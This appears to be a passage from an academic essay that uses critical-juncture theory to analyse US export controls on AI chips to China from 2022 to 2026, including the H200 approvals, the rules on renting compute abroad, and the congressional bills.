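Governments have often changed their minds about export controls on AI chips, so these controls are a good case for Capoccia and Kelemen's questions about decision-makers, their options and what difference another choice would have made. The table combines accounts in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

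| Date | American decision | Effect on Chinese firms' access |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips | Narrower |
| October 2023 | No export to third countries of chips meant for firms based in China | Narrower, though firms could apparently still rent chips abroad |
| 2025 | Government drops the AI Diffusion Rule and puts nothing in its place | Wider, through renting |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Wider on paper |
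| November 2026 | Licence needed for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese firms | Narrower |

American law lets the Commerce Department allow or block chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, but two major decisions apparently came from outside the department. President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, after an agreement with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issues export rules, described the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement between the agencies.

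Washington could block a chip transfer alone, but it needed the Chinese government's consent to complete one. China discouraged companies from buying the H200 so that they would use Chinese processors, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

The US government could have kept its presumption that it would refuse applications to sell H200s to China. It could also have allowed sales of Nvidia's newer chips, which stayed off-limits. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The government had already tried charging for access. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip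 to China gets the greenlight*. For the H200 it asked for 25 percent.

Another option came close in late 2025, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* recounts that Huang met Trump, the act was dropped from the final version of the annual defence bill, and the administration cleared the H200 weeks later.

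Capoccia and Kelemen use the term near miss for a juncture that ends without the change it almost brought, but it is hard to establish how close the change came. The Baruch Plan reached a vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission but never had much chance of Soviet consent. The GAIN AI Act had a real chance if it was in the bill until the last negotiations, although nobody knows whether Trump would have accepted it. The two paths also differed less than their supporters suggest, because the January rule required that exports to China not reduce supply to American customers and capped them at half of what those customers received.

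Saif Khan, a White House official under President Biden, estimated that the January rule would allow about two million chips into China, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. He said that was as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned. An H200 has about the same raw processing performance as an H100, so adding two million of them all at once at the end of 2025 would have raised China's share of the world's AI computing power from about 10 to 18 percent. In Gan's model of a pause, if China is six months behind, this would have shortened the period in which an agreement is possible from about eight months to about two.

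The actual transfer was much smaller. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), citing a congressional committee, reports that the government had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested by 11 May 2026. China then refused most deliveries, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, without explaining why. Even the full two million would have lost importance quickly. If the world's stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, they would be less than 4 percent of it a year later.

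### What the reversals show

The reversals are good evidence of real choice. The American lead in chips, the rivalry with China and the law on exports changed little between January 2025, when Biden's government published the Diffusion Rule, and January 2026, when Trump's government opened H200 sales, so they cannot by themselves explain the opposite policies. The change of president after the 2024 election and Nvidia's growing influence help to explain the shift, but they affected policy through the decisions of a few people who had alternatives.

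The same reversals count against calling the chip controls a completed juncture. A juncture is complete once the opening for change has closed, but American chip policy has stayed open for four years, and no decision has prevented a later one from undoing it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes that the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. This resembles what Levitsky and Murillo expect of weak institutions, where the losers of one struggle soon overturn the result and another struggle begins. An allocation of chips based on such rules does very little to bind later governments.

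The controls may have had a more lasting effect on China's own chip industry. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that Chinese companies developed their own chips after the United States blocked exports, and that by the time it offered the H200, Beijing preferred to protect them. The terms of the offer were a further obstacle, because the chips had to pass through American territory so that the government could collect its 25 percent, and Chinese officials reportedly worried that they might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Lifting a control therefore did not restore the earlier market. China might have built up its chipmakers anyway, so nobody can say how much of this industry exists because of the controls. If much of it does, the 2022 decision did lasting harm to the interests of American chipmakers.

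Some of the most important changes were also gradual. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China. For three years this appeared to let Chinese firms rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and developers built data centres to serve them. In November 2026 BIS announced that the phrase had covered renting all along, although its earlier guidance had said providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. This is conversion, since officials kept the wording but changed its effect. BIS also layered new controls on the old ones by adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The combined effect could be large. The new licence requirement applies to data centres that give firms based in China, or in 21 other countries, more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips supply.

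Several bills in Congress could make the next decision harder to undo. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can with arms sales, and a future president could not remove that power alone. The bills gained support in November after media reports linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy. On 1 December he conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. In Soifer's terms, the scandal was a permissive condition because it weakened the resistance that had stopped earlier bills. Lawmakers already had proposals ready.

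As of the latest reports, the outcome is still open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on older chips were needed yet. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that lawmakers might attach several measures to the defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group works on AI safety, estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple would pass. If they fail, Congress will have narrowly failed to pass such measures twice in about a year.

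### Naming a juncture before its legacy

Historians usually identify a critical juncture after they know what it led to. Lipset and Rokkan started from the party systems of the 1960s and looked back for the conflicts that had produced them. Nobody can do this for AI, so calling the present a critical juncture is a forecast that choices made now will have a long legacy.

Hindsight makes such forecasts look more reliable than they are, for the same reason that looking only at surviving arrangements makes early decisions seem more durable than they are. Historians who start from ten lasting legacies may find an upheaval behind each one, even if 90 other upheavals had no lasting effect.

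The forecast can also affect what it predicts. Capoccia describes Mark Blyth's argument that powerful groups win the power to design new institutions by persuading others what kind of crisis they are in, as governments did during the Depression and business groups did during the inflation of the 1970s. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological threshold. The change may happen before the technology arrives or prevent it from arriving. If enough officials believe that the period for shaping AI is short, they may crowd their decisions into a few years and create a juncture that the technology alone would not have produced.

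Several developments over the next decade would count against the first two premises. If presidents in the 2030s can still reverse chip policy as easily as they did in 2025, and the distribution of compute changes with each reversal, the choices of the 2020s will have had little lasting effect on who holds compute. If countries with similar institutions choose different AI policies and end up with similar distributions of power, while countries with different institutions choose the same policies and end up with different distributions, antecedent conditions will have mattered more than choice. If unions, courts or importing states repeatedly overturn the decisions of those who hold compute and weights, those holdings will have mattered less than the second premise implies.

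A steady fall in labour's share of income, in countries with very different governments and policies, would support the gradual account. A fall of a few percentage points would be weak evidence, since ordinary shifts in trade or technology could cause it. A fall from 60 to 40 percent that taxes, elections and strikes all failed to reverse would be much harder to explain as the work of a few people in a short period.
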